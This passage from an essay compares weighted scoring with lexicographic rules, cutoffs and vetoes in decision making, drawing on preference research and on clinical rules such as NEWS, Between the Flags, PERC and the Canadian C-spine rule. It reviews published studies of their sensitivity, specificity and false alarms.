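| Adjustment for the narrow price range | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
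|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partial (index of 0.62) | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Without an adjustment, the Cavalier wins by a wide margin because of a saving of about 1%. With the partial adjustment, which matches what Fischer found for swing weighting, it still wins narrowly.

A lexicographic rule leads to the same mistake. If the buyer ranks price first, she takes the Cavalier, because it is the cheapest by $100. But after the full adjustment, price has the smallest of the four weights, so it should be ranked last. Even a rule that needs only an order must therefore rank the improvements on offer, and that ranking changes with the list of options just as the weights do.

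Monat proposes changing the scale rather than the weights. The buyer names a price bad enough to score 0 and one good enough to score 10, regardless of which options are on the list. For televisions costing $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200, end points of $6,000 and $4,000 give scores of 4.75, 4.6 and 4.0, so small differences in price produce small differences in score. This fits the evidence that people think of importance in general terms and resist revising it for each new list. But the difficult judgment is now choosing the end points. Raising the worst price to $7,000 would shrink the gap between the cheapest and most expensive televisions from 0.75 points to 0.5.

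### Dividing an attribute in two

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weigh three objectives spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives with more detail received significantly more weight under several methods. Methods that derive weights from judgments of whole options reduced the effect somewhat.

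Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose the traveller moves only halfway from equal weights to her own weights of 0.5 for cleanliness, 0.3 for location and 0.2 for price. With these three attributes, she reports about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27. If the analyst splits location into walking distance and quietness, she starts from 0.25 for each of the four attributes and reports 0.375 for cleanliness, 0.2 for each half of location and 0.225 for price. Location now totals 0.4, more than cleanliness.

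Splitting an attribute can affect a lexicographic rule too. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that splitting can raise or lower an attribute's weight and may change the ranking of the attributes. It also gives a reason to prefer orders to weights, since people's answers mainly reflected the rank of the attributes and only partly the strength of their preferences. People apparently express ranks best, even though ranks are not fully stable.

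### Choosing against matching

The psychologist Paul Slovic first noticed a gap between choosing and matching in the 1970s. In one experiment, people compared a baseball player who batted .287 with one who batted .273 and hit 26 home runs, and stated how many home runs the first would need to be as valuable as the second. When they later chose between players they had matched in this way, they tended to take the one with the higher batting average, the more important attribute. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, Slovic argued that people choose by methods that are easy to explain and justify to themselves and others.

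Tversky, Sattath and Slovic named this the prominence effect in 1988. Fischer and Hawkins, in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that it extends beyond choice. The most important attribute also counted for more when people judged how strongly they preferred one option than when they matched options or put a money value on them. Its weight in ratings fell in between. Their explanation is that qualitative questions lead people to look for the option that is better on the most important attribute, while quantitative questions lead them to work out amounts.

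The gap also appears in moral decisions. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, asked people how many male patients one medical project must save to be as attractive as another that saves 100 female patients. Between 88% and 95% gave answers that valued men and women equally. When the same people then had to choose between the two projects, over 80% picked the one that saved women.

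That result is less contradictory than it looks. If two projects save equal numbers, even a slight preference settles the choice, so the 80% shows which way people lean but not how far. Someone who puts the number of lives first and uses sex only to break ties would answer both questions this way. But tie-breaking does not explain all eight dilemmas in the study. For example, people chose to help children over adults even when they had matched the projects so that the children's project saved fewer patients. They had already allowed for age when matching the projects, and their choices still leaned further towards the children.

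### Is there a stable value underneath?

Some of the instability is ordinary noise. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) report in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that people who see the same pair of gambles twice typically reverse about a quarter of their choices when the gambles have similar average winnings but different risks. In a larger experiment with 53 people and five sessions, only one person made identical choices in the last three.

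Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain when choices are noisiest by dividing the difference in value between two options by a measure of how much the options differ overall. For a weighted sum, this ratio is the net lead divided by the sum of the leads in both directions. Hotel B leads D by 1.5 points on cleanliness and trails by 0.6 each on location and price, so the ratio is 0.3/2.7, or 0.11. When one option dominates, the other has no leads and the ratio is 1.

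Shubatt and Yang tested how trade-offs affect choices, using phone plans that had up to four kinds of charge. Participants knew how much data a customer used and had to find the cheapest plan for her. On repeated problems, they contradicted themselves about 5% of the time when one plan nearly dominated, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were largest. The pattern held after controlling for the difference in cost between the plans. Every charge was in dollars, so participants did not have to decide what mattered to them, but they still struggled to add up the advantages and disadvantages.

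Shubatt and Yang also found that people can reverse their ranking of two options when the unit they answer in changes. In choices between gambles, people favoured a likely small prize over an unlikely large one. When they stated how much cash each gamble was worth, they valued the riskier one more. When they instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble, they valued the safer one more. In Shubatt and Yang's model, one stable preference can produce all three results, because people who find a comparison difficult give answers closer to the middle of the scale they are using.

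If that is right, the trade-offs exist but are hard to measure, so asking in several ways and combining the answers should help. If people instead construct their values in response to each question, the combined answer just reflects the mix of questions asked. These experiments suggest that noise is part of the explanation, but they do not rule out construction. Rieskamp and colleagues note that there is no real consensus on whether choices or stated prices better measure preference.

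Forcing people to choose can also bias estimates of their weights. Flanigan and Si simulated people with known weights on five features and had a program learn those weights from their answers. Each simulated person had to choose even when she was torn or indifferent between two options. If she then went by her most important feature, the program gave that feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. If she tossed a coin, the program did not show this bias. The simulation shows what happens if people settle hard cases lexicographically, and the prominence effect suggests that many do.

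The resulting decisions were better than the weights. The rule learned from lexicographic answers lost an average of only 1.1% of the value available in each decision, and at most 17%. With coin tosses, the average loss was 0.5% and the maximum was 21%. Overweighting a feature that is already important often leaves the best option unchanged, but the error matters more if someone publishes the weights as a statement of what people value.

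Some values do not show up when cases are compared one at a time. Flanigan and Si describe someone who mainly wants two people to receive equal shares but slightly favours one of them, a relative. When asked who should receive a particular item, she cannot apply equality unless she knows who gets the others. Her answers therefore reflect only the slight favouritism, and a program that learned from them would give everything to the relative. A lexicographic rule or a cutoff applied to one case at a time would also miss her preference for equality.

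### The case for priorities and vetoes

People can rank attributes by importance more easily than they can assign weights to them. Baucells Alibés and colleagues showed that the ranking is enough to identify the best option whenever one option cumulatively dominates the rest, and that the likely loss from relying on it is moderate when the attributes are yes/no.

Another argument concerns values that people refuse to trade, which the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called protected values in 1997. Someone who thinks it wrong to destroy an ancient forest may say that no sum of money would make it right. If an analyst asks her what payment would exactly make up for the loss, she can refuse to answer or invent a number that misrepresents her view. A rule that prohibits destroying the forest represents her view without requiring a price.

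A veto also blocks options that a weighted sum would rank first. Suppose hotels are marked out of 10, and a cleanliness mark of 4 is unacceptable but 5 is acceptable. The dirtier hotel might score 10 on everything else and its rival 0. For the weighted sum to reject the dirtier hotel even then, the weight on cleanliness must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. Location and price would then have little influence on the choice between two clean hotels. A minimum mark for cleanliness rejects the dirty hotel without changing the weights.

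### What strict priority commits someone to

Strict priority gives the top value unlimited weight, although people often defend it as a way to avoid weighing an important value against others. If cleanliness comes strictly first, a hotel that scores 8.01 for cleanliness and 0 on two other criteria beats one that scores 8, 10 and 10. The gain of 0.01 outweighs a loss of 20 points, and any smaller gain would too, so no finite rate of exchange describes the preference.

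Few people accept strict priority for one value when it requires a large sacrifice of another. Driving to a hotel carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian, and anyone who ranked avoiding that risk strictly first would never drive on holiday. Protected values can also conflict with each other, as when cutting a firebreak through an ancient forest would save a village. Someone who refuses to trade either value then has no rule for deciding. A person who says a value has no price may mean that its price is very high or that she finds the question offensive, and neither is strict priority.

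Debreu proved in 1954 that no numerical score can represent an order that gives one continuous quantity strict priority over another. Suppose hotels are ranked by cleanliness first and then by price, each of which can take any value from 0 to 10, and some function u gives every hotel a number, with better hotels getting higher numbers.

1. For any level of cleanliness c, the hotel (c, 10) beats (c, 0). So u(c, 10) is greater than u(c, 0), and there is an interval between the two numbers.
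2. A cleaner hotel beats both of these, even with 0 for price. Its interval therefore lies entirely above the first one, and the intervals for different levels of cleanliness never overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, and no fraction lies in two of the intervals. There must then be at least as many fractions as levels of cleanliness.
4. But it is possible to put all fractions in a numbered list, and impossible to do this for all the real numbers between 0 and 10. So the function u cannot exist.

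The result applies to every possible score, whether curved or a weighted sum, so a method that works by maximising a single number cannot represent these preferences. It does not apply when hotels are marked in whole numbers from 0 to 10, because steep enough weights then reproduce the order. Strict priority is still consistent, since it ranks all the hotels without cycles.

Because the preference jumps, a small error in the first reading can also settle the choice. Using more decimal places makes this worse by removing the ties that would let price count. Rounding the scores restores the ties, but a tiny difference can still decide the choice near a rounding boundary. Ignoring small differences can lead to cyclic preferences.

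### Are cutoffs any steadier than weights?

A minimum avoids the unlimited exchange rate, because cleanliness above the line no longer outweighs everything else. But someone still has to choose the line, and people are easily swayed when they name numbers. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi River. Those who first read that it was more than 200 miles long gave an average estimate of about 700 miles, while those who read that it was less than 20,000 miles long gave an average of about 10,000. A person asked whether the minimum mark should be above or below 8 may be swayed in the same way, although the experiment concerned a fact and not a value.

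In the table of four hotels, weighted scoring after screening picks B for any cleanliness cutoff up to 7, C for a cutoff of 8 and A for a cutoff of 9. With no cutoff, B scores highest as long as the weight on cleanliness is between about 0.44 and 0.68 and the other weights keep their ratio. It isn't clear whether a wrong cutoff or a wrong weight is the more serious mistake. A cutoff works better than a weight when something real changes at that point, such as whether a wheelchair fits through the door. Legal limits, such as those in food-safety law, have a different advantage, because everyone faces the same limit even if its position is partly arbitrary.

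### Deciding with an order and rough limits

The traveller can also keep her order and consider every set of weights consistent with it, without adopting strict priority or choosing exact weights. If cleanliness matters at least as much as location, and location at least as much as price, her weights must be a mixture of the first three rows of this table.

| Weights on cleanliness, location and price | A | B | C | D |
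|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Average of the three: 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Largest shortfall from the best hotel | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Share of all such weights under which it wins | 27.5% | 59.6% | 2.5% | 10.4% |

The fourth row uses rank-order weights, which depend only on the attributes' order of importance. For three attributes they are (1 + ½ + ⅓)/3, (½ + ⅓)/3 and (⅓)/3. B scores highest under these weights, as it did under her own. The lexicographic rule selects A, which is the best hotel under only about a quarter of the weights that fit the same order.

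The last two rows show how far the choice depends on the exact weights. B has the smallest worst-case shortfall, and it wins most often if all weights that fit her ranking are equally likely. Since B does not win under all of them, the traveller can then ask a narrower question, such as whether cleanliness deserves more than two-thirds of the weight. If not, she can rule out A.

She can apply a minimum requirement before this check. If she refuses any hotel that scores below 5 for cleanliness, D drops out and the share of weights under which B wins rises to 70%. The shortfall test is less reliable here, because removing D changes its answer from B to C, whose largest shortfall is now 1.7, against 2.0 for the other two. She might reasonably rely more on how often a hotel wins.

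Rank-order weights do not solve the range problem. If the car buyer ranks price first and the other three attributes equal second, price gets a weight of 0.52 and the Cavalier beats the Accord by 5.2 to 4.8. If she instead ranks the improvements one car offers over the other, price comes last with a weight of 0.06, and the Accord scores 9.4. Trying a range of weights reveals the problem, because the winner changes when the weight on price passes 0.5. She then only has to decide whether saving $200 is worth more to her than better fuel economy, performance and style together.

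She may still be unable to answer, and an analyst can learn from that too. Flanigan and Si let their simulated people say that they were torn or indifferent. At a moderate level of indecision, the total error in the learned weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. When the simulated people had to choose, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though their answers followed the standard model of choice exactly. An "I can't decide" means that the two options are close in value or that there are strong reasons for each, and either fact narrows the range of possible weights. Real people might use the option to avoid thinking, which the simulation did not model. But 18 of 20 people in kidney-allocation interviews that Flanigan and Si examined showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult.

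## Do single-trigger rules or weighted scores catch more patients in danger?

A judgment that a patient is in danger, unlike a preference, turns out to be right or wrong, often within a day. Nurses on general wards regularly measure each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood oxygen and alertness. The hospital needs a rule for when to call a doctor to the bedside based on those readings.

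Hospitals in New South Wales use a single-trigger system called Between the Flags. *Between the Flags* (Zanotti, 2023) describes it as a standard trigger with a standard response. Each vital sign has a yellow zone and a red zone. One reading in the yellow zone triggers a review on the ward, and one in the red zone triggers a call to a rapid response team. Normal readings on other vital signs can't cancel the response. The rule is therefore disjunctive for alarms, since any one abnormal reading is enough, and conjunctive for leaving a patient alone, since every reading must be normal.

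British hospitals use a weighted total, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012. Each of six vital signs earns 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who is receiving oxygen gets 2 more. The current version, NEWS2, combines the total with a single trigger. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets out these responses:

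| Score | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 0–4 | Low | Ward-based |
| 3 points on any one sign | Low to medium | Urgent, ward-based |
| Total of 5–6 | Medium | Urgent |
| Total of 7 or more | High | Urgent or emergency, with critical care staff |

Suppose one patient has a systolic blood pressure of 88 and is otherwise normal, which gives her 3 points on NEWS2. Another breathes 22 times a minute (2 points) and has a pulse of 105, blood oxygen of 94% and a temperature of 38.4°C (1 point each), for a total of 5. A single-trigger rule that reacts only to extreme readings triggers a call for help for the first patient but not the second. A cutoff of 5 on the total triggers one only for the second, and NEWS2 triggers one for both.

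### Adding a single trigger to a total

The value of an extra trigger depends on how many more patients in danger it catches for each extra call. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) measured this in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high*, using 942,887 sets of readings from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. They counted deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care within 24 hours.

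The risk roughly doubled with each extra point on the total. Compared with patients who had a total of 5, the odds of a serious outcome were 0.26 times as high for patients with a total of 3 from one extreme reading, and 0.53 times as high for patients with a total of 4 that included a 3 on one sign. These figures are almost exactly what the total alone would predict, since doubling with each point gives 0.25 and 0.5. An extreme reading carried slightly more risk than the same points spread over several signs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

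Calling a doctor for any single score of 3, as well as for totals of 5 or more, would have raised the number of calls from 220 to 307 a day. Staff could have caught 3.08 serious outcomes a day in advance, up from 2.99. Using the total alone would therefore have taken about 74 calls for each outcome caught, while adding the single-score rule would have taken roughly 1,000 more calls for each additional outcome.

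Two later studies made the same comparison. *Predicting clinical deterioration with Q-ADDS compared to NEWS, Between the Flags* (Campbell, Conway and colleagues, 2020) used 224,912 admissions to a Chicago hospital. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025) followed 511 frail patients with a median age of 85 in three Belgian hospitals.

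| Study | Rise in alarms from adding the single trigger | Events caught by a total of 5 or more | Events caught with the single trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | 40% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Campbell and colleagues | 30% | 44% | 49% |
| Baeyens and colleagues | 68% | 30% | 36% |

The levels are so different because Jarvis and colleagues counted an outcome as caught if any reading in the previous day raised an alarm, while the other two studies scored every set of readings separately. When Jarvis and colleagues drew one random set of readings from each stay, the total score caught 70.5% of outcomes, and adding the extra trigger raised this to 75.2%. Frequently measured patients have many chances to cross an alarm threshold, which helps any rule catch them.

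In the Belgian study, the extra trigger produced 356 more alerts. About 34 of them, or one in ten, came before a real event, compared with more than one in three alerts from the total score alone. The events there were also milder, since 91% were urgent treatments such as antibiotics or fluids.

These figures may understate the value of the single trigger. Jarvis and colleagues point out that staff notice one very abnormal reading more easily than several slightly abnormal ones, and can more easily choose a treatment for it. Some patients with a single 3 may have avoided a serious outcome because staff acted, and they would then appear low-risk in the data.

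The position of the cutoff also matters. Clinicians on the committee behind NEWS chose the single-3 rule by consensus, using points from a score designed to predict death from its total. Only a temperature of 35.0°C or below carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. Jarvis and colleagues therefore suggest single triggers should start at more extreme values. Campbell and colleagues tried this with blood pressure, lowering the limit for an emergency call from 90 to 80 mmHg. The share of hospital stays with such an alert fell from 18% to 10%, while sensitivity fell from 17% to 14%.

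The Royal College kept the rule that a single score of 3 triggers a review, and its guidance adds that new confusion scores 3. The US Veterans Health Administration also uses NEWS but tells staff that a single 3 should not drive intervention on its own. Baeyens and colleagues recommend rechecking all the vital signs immediately after a single extreme reading, which removes many alarms caused by one bad measurement.

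### Whole systems compared

Most comparisons of complete systems report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a random patient who goes on to deteriorate has a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also includes MEWS, an older and simpler weighted total, and eCART, a statistical model that adds laboratory results and patient characteristics to the vital signs.

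| Study | Data | Between the Flags | MEWS | NEWS | eCART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | Five US hospitals | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Liu and colleagues (deaths, California) | 773,477 hospital stays | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 | – |
| Campbell and colleagues | 224,912 admissions | 0.64 | – | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The single-trigger system ranks last in every row. The first row comes from Green, Lander and colleagues (2018), *Comparison of the Between the Flags calling criteria to the MEWS, NEWS*. The second comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, whose full data set covers 1,487,263 stays in 28 hospitals. Figures in different rows are not comparable because Liu and colleagues used each patient's highest score during the stay, while the other studies scored each set of readings.

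AUC exaggerates the gap, however, because it penalises a rule that sorts patients into few groups. For a yes/no alarm, AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. In another Portsmouth study, NEWS had an AUC of 0.88, and a cutoff of 7 gave a sensitivity of 44.5% and a specificity of 97.4%. If the hospital had kept only that one alarm, the AUC would have been 0.71. Between the Flags has only three levels, so most pairs of patients tie. By a rough calculation, NEWS with only its two official cutoffs would have an AUC of about 0.68 in Campbell and colleagues' data, about halfway between the AUCs of the full NEWS and Between the Flags.

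Comparing the alarms themselves is fairer. Green and colleagues did this by setting each score's cutoffs to match the specificity of the Between the Flags red zone (95.0%) and yellow zone (27.5%). At those cutoffs, NEWS and MEWS caught no more adverse events than Between the Flags. Only eCART caught more, by 13 per 10,000 patients at the red level and 22 at the yellow level.

Campbell and colleagues' results are less favourable to single triggers:

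| Alarm | Share of events caught | Share of readings that raise it | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the Flags, red | 19% | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| NEWS, 7 or more | 24% | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| eCART, emergency level | 29% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Between the Flags, yellow | 66% | 41% | 1.8% |
| NEWS, 5 or more or any single 3 | 49% | 13% | 4.4% |

For emergency calls, NEWS caught more events with fewer alarms, so it was better however a hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms. For early reviews, the yellow zone caught many more events than NEWS and gave 53 hours' warning rather than 48. But two in every five sets of readings raised a yellow alarm, and 98% of those alarms were not followed by an event. A ward that can't answer that many alarms won't catch the 66% of events that the yellow zone flagged.

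In the broadest test of single triggers, *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency*, Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016) applied 44 sets of criteria to 2,245,778 sets of readings from Portsmouth. Typical criteria call an emergency team if the pulse is below 40 or above 120. The sets caught between 19.6% and 71.2% of outcomes (death, cardiac arrest or intensive care admission), with specificity between 71.5% and 98.5%. Some sets caught more patients than a NEWS cutoff of 7, but all of those raised more false alarms. For every set, some range of NEWS scores gave a better balance of sensitivity and specificity, both for the combined outcome and for each outcome separately. A hospital can also adjust the cutoff on a weighted score to suit its staffing, whereas each set of single triggers has a fixed balance between missed patients and false alarms.

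I trust the direction of these results more than their size. Several of the Portsmouth researchers had helped develop NEWS or had ties to the software that recorded the readings. Developers of eCART took part in the Green, Campbell and Liu studies. But Liu and colleagues left eCART out and still found that NEWS flagged the fewest patients at every level of sensitivity.

Their study also tested tallying, in the form of two common screens for severe infection that count abnormal signs. One of them, qSOFA, is positive when at least two of three signs are abnormal. It flagged 13% to 16% of patients and caught 59% to 63% of those who died. A NEWS cutoff of 8 flagged 16% and caught 72% to 74%. Across both states, NEWS would have identified 4,099 more of the patients who died than qSOFA. NEWS also uses more signs and grades each one, so this doesn't show that equal weights are the reason qSOFA caught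 fewer deaths.

Newer models that use more computation can outperform older weighted scores such as NEWS and MEWS, but they don't always. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), the latest eCART scored 0.834, against 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for MEWS. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. eCART led with 0.895 and NEWS had 0.829, but the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model, had only 0.808.

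*Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) reports that in intensive care, a NEWS2 cutoff of 7 caught 40% of cardiac arrest cases with 0.76 alarms per bed per day, while the machine-learning model caught 42% with 0.05. NEWS2 was designed for ordinary wards, where most patients are far less ill, so the ratio between the two alarm rates would probably be smaller there.

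### The case for single triggers

The strongest recent case for single-trigger rules comes from a veterans' hospital near Chicago, where staff call a team for any one of 14 warning signs. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) examined 182 such calls. Only 10 of the patients (5.5%) would have had a NEWS total of 7 or more, and 158 would have had 4 or less. Yet 122 of them moved to a higher level of care, including 58 who went to intensive care.

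The study's design made a poor result for NEWS almost inevitable. Every patient in the study had already set off the single-trigger system, so that system could not miss anyone. The researchers also seem to have given NEWS points only for the signs that prompted the call. One sign earns at most 3 points, or 5 if it involves oxygen, so a patient with a single warning sign could not reach 7, however ill she was.

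Gazmuri and colleagues also report three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions, or 0.8 per 1,000, compared with 1.4 to 11.8 per 1,000 in other veterans' hospitals. With only three arrests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000. The low rate is surely also due in part to the more than 20 years the hospital had spent building the system, and to the intensive care nurse and doctor who reached the bedside within ten minutes.

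Nearly half of the signs that triggered these calls (116 of 245) have no equivalent in NEWS. The second most common was "condition of concern". A weighted score can include only what is on the chart, so British guidance lets a worried nurse call for help whatever the score.

### Do staff follow the rule, and do patients benefit?

All the accuracy figures hold in practice only if staff add up the points correctly and then act on them. The review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (2019) describes a study in which staff miscalculated NEWS for 18.9% of patients and responded inadequately in 25.9% of cases. In a simulation, only 11% of trained nurses calculated MEWS correctly. A single trigger needs no arithmetic, which is an advantage on paper charts, although electronic records now add up the points.

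Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, studied what happened after high scores on respiratory wards in Nottingham. Outside office hours, 8,971 sets of readings had a NEWS2 total of 5 or more, but only 586 of them (6.5%) led to an urgent medical review. Nurses there may decide not to call a doctor, for instance if a treatment plan is already in place.

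Staff treated a single extreme reading as more urgent than the same points spread across several signs, in line with the official trigger. Among patients with a total of 4, they called a doctor in 4.7% of cases when one sign scored 3 and in 0.7% when none did. At a total of 3, the rates were 2.8% and 0.4% respectively. But even when one sign scored 3, they ignored the trigger more than 95% of the time. About 58% of all reviews led to a change in treatment. The share was lowest, at 38%, when the total was exactly 5, which suggests that staff made some of those calls only because the protocol required them.

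There is much less evidence that any of these systems saves lives than that they predict deaths. Gazmuri and colleagues cite a 2021 Cochrane review, which concluded that early-warning and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions. The review covered 11 studies and 666,131 patients, according to *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (2026), and included both single-trigger criteria and summed scores. Electronic systems have a similar record. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (2026) collected 70 results, of which 12 showed higher accuracy and six showed lower mortality.

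### Clearing patients with a checklist

In emergency departments, doctors often face the opposite task of deciding who can safely go without a test. A blood clot in the lung, or pulmonary embolism, can kill, but its symptoms are common and the definitive scan exposes the patient to radiation. The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC) let a doctor who already thinks a clot unlikely stop there if the patient passes all eight checks:

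- under 50 years old
- pulse below 100
- blood oxygen of at least 95%
- no coughing up of blood
- no oestrogen treatment
- no previous clot
- no swelling in one leg
- no recent surgery or serious injury

The Wells score is a weighted sum for the same disease. It gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg and 3 if no other diagnosis is more likely. A fast pulse, recent surgery or immobility, and a previous clot add 1.5 points each, and coughing up blood and cancer add 1 each. Patients with 4 points or fewer have a blood test and get a scan only if the result is abnormal. Suppose a 30-year-old woman on the contraceptive pill has chest pain, normal readings and a likelier explanation, such as a pulled muscle. She fails PERC because of the pill, but her Wells score is 0.

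Doctors use PERC to decide whether to test at all and the Wells score to decide which test comes next. In a Dutch study of 3,306 patients published in 2006, a Wells score of 4 or less together with a normal blood test cleared about a third of the patients, and about 0.5% of those cleared later turned out to have a clot. PERC clears fewer people but doesn't need the blood test.

### Why a long checklist misses so few

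A rule that flags a patient when any one check is abnormal can be very sensitive even if each check is weak. If each of eight independent checks is abnormal in 35% of patients with a clot and 15% of those without one, the rule misses a patient with a clot only when all eight checks are normal, which has a probability of 0.65⁸, or 3%. Its sensitivity is therefore 97%, although each check alone would miss 65% of clots. The probability that all eight checks are normal in a patient without a clot is 0.85⁸, or 27%, so the other 73% of these patients go on to tests they don't need.

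A ninth check of the same quality would raise sensitivity by about one point, to 98%, and lower specificity by four points, to 23%. The loss grows relative to the gain because the rule soon has few cases left to catch. Real checks overlap, so real figures differ, but not by much here. In Kline and colleagues' 2008 test on 8,138 American patients, PERC combined with a doctor's low suspicion had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 21.9%.

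Even with high sensitivity, the rule is less safe in groups where clots are more common. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a clot, a rule with those figures clears about 209 people, of whom one or two (0.6%) have a clot. If 300 have one, it clears about 161 people, of whom about eight (nearly 5%) have a clot. That is why PERC applies only to patients whom the doctor already considers low-risk. The non-compensatory checklist therefore depends on an earlier judgment that weighs everything the doctor knows.

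PROPER, a French trial that Freund and colleagues published in 2018, tested whether using PERC harms patients. It involved 1,916 low-risk patients at 14 emergency departments, each of which used PERC for one period and its usual tests for another, in random order. Over three months, one of 962 patients in the PERC group had a clot that doctors had missed at first, compared with none of 954 in the other group. The difference was well within the 1.5-percentage-point limit the researchers had set beforehand. About 13% of patients in the PERC group and 23% in the other group had a scan, and the typical visit was about half an hour shorter with PERC.

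Doctors found clots at the first visit in 1.5% of the PERC group and 2.7% of the usual-testing group. That difference could be chance, or PERC may miss some small clots that would never cause trouble, in which case finding them would have exposed patients to blood thinners for little benefit. The trial compared PERC with usual testing, not with the Wells score, so it doesn't show whether PERC or the Wells score is better. Unlike most of the early-warning systems, though, PERC has been tested in a randomised trial that measured what happened to patients.

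### Two rules for neck injuries

After an accident, doctors must decide who needs an X-ray of the neck. Under the American NEXUS rule, a patient can skip the X-ray if they meet five conditions: no tenderness along the middle of the neck, no sign of nerve damage, normal alertness, no intoxication and no other injury painful enough to distract from a neck injury.

The Canadian C-spine rule has three steps. A patient with any high-risk factor, such as being 65 or older, a dangerous accident or tingling in the limbs, gets an X-ray. A patient with none of these also gets one unless she has at least one reassuring feature, such as a simple rear-end collision, having walked since the accident or no tenderness in the midline of the neck. If she has such a feature and can turn her head 45 degrees each way, the doctor clears her without an X-ray.

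Stiell and colleagues compared the rules in 2003 on 8,283 patients in Canadian emergency departments, 169 of whom had an important neck injury. The main figures leave out patients whose doctors had not completed the Canadian rule.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients who would need an X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian C-spine rule | 99.4% | 45.1% | 55.9% |
| NEXUS | 90.7% | 36.8% | 66.6% |

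The Canadian rule did better on both measures, which tightening or loosening a cutoff could not achieve. Its second question is probably part of the reason. Each NEXUS condition can only send more people for an X-ray, whereas any one of several reassuring features gets a patient past the Canadian rule's second question. A 30-year-old with a tender neck after a simple rear-end collision goes straight to X-ray under NEXUS, but under the Canadian rule he can go home without one if he can turn his head. Accepting any one of several features at one step recovers some of the specificity that a rule loses by requiring patients to meet every condition.

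There are two reasons for caution. First, Stiell's group had developed the Canadian rule, and NEXUS caught more than 99% of important injuries in its original American study of 34,069 patients. The gap of almost nine points in sensitivity may therefore depend on how the Canadian doctors interpreted conditions such as "distracting injury". Second, doctors skipped the head-turning test in 845 patients, about one in ten. If all of them had been X-rayed, the Canadian rule's specificity would have dropped to about 40%, still higher than that of NEXUS.

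### Trees for heart attacks and pneumonia

The Canadian rule has the form of a fast-and-frugal tree, since either of its first two questions can send a patient straight to X-ray. The best-known medical tree from the heuristics literature is for suspected heart attacks. Green and Mehr (1997) worked at a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about nine in ten patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, though most did not need it. The researchers had introduced a weighted model that required a chart of probabilities and a pocket calculator. Doctors' decisions improved and stayed better after the chart was taken away. The doctors appeared to have learned which cues mattered and did not seem to need the exact weights.

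Green and Mehr therefore reduced the decision to three questions. A patient with a particular change in the ST segment of the heart tracing goes to coronary care at once. Without that change, a patient whose main complaint is not chest pain goes to an ordinary bed. If chest pain is the main complaint, a patient with any one of a few further risk factors goes to coronary care. In their comparison, this decision tree caught more heart attacks than the doctors had, with fewer false alarms, and also did better than the weighted model.

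This famous result comes from fewer than 100 patients, about 15 of whom had a heart attack, so one more missed case would lower sensitivity by nearly seven percentage points. The weighted model was also at a disadvantage because it came from other hospitals, while the researchers designed the tree for local use.

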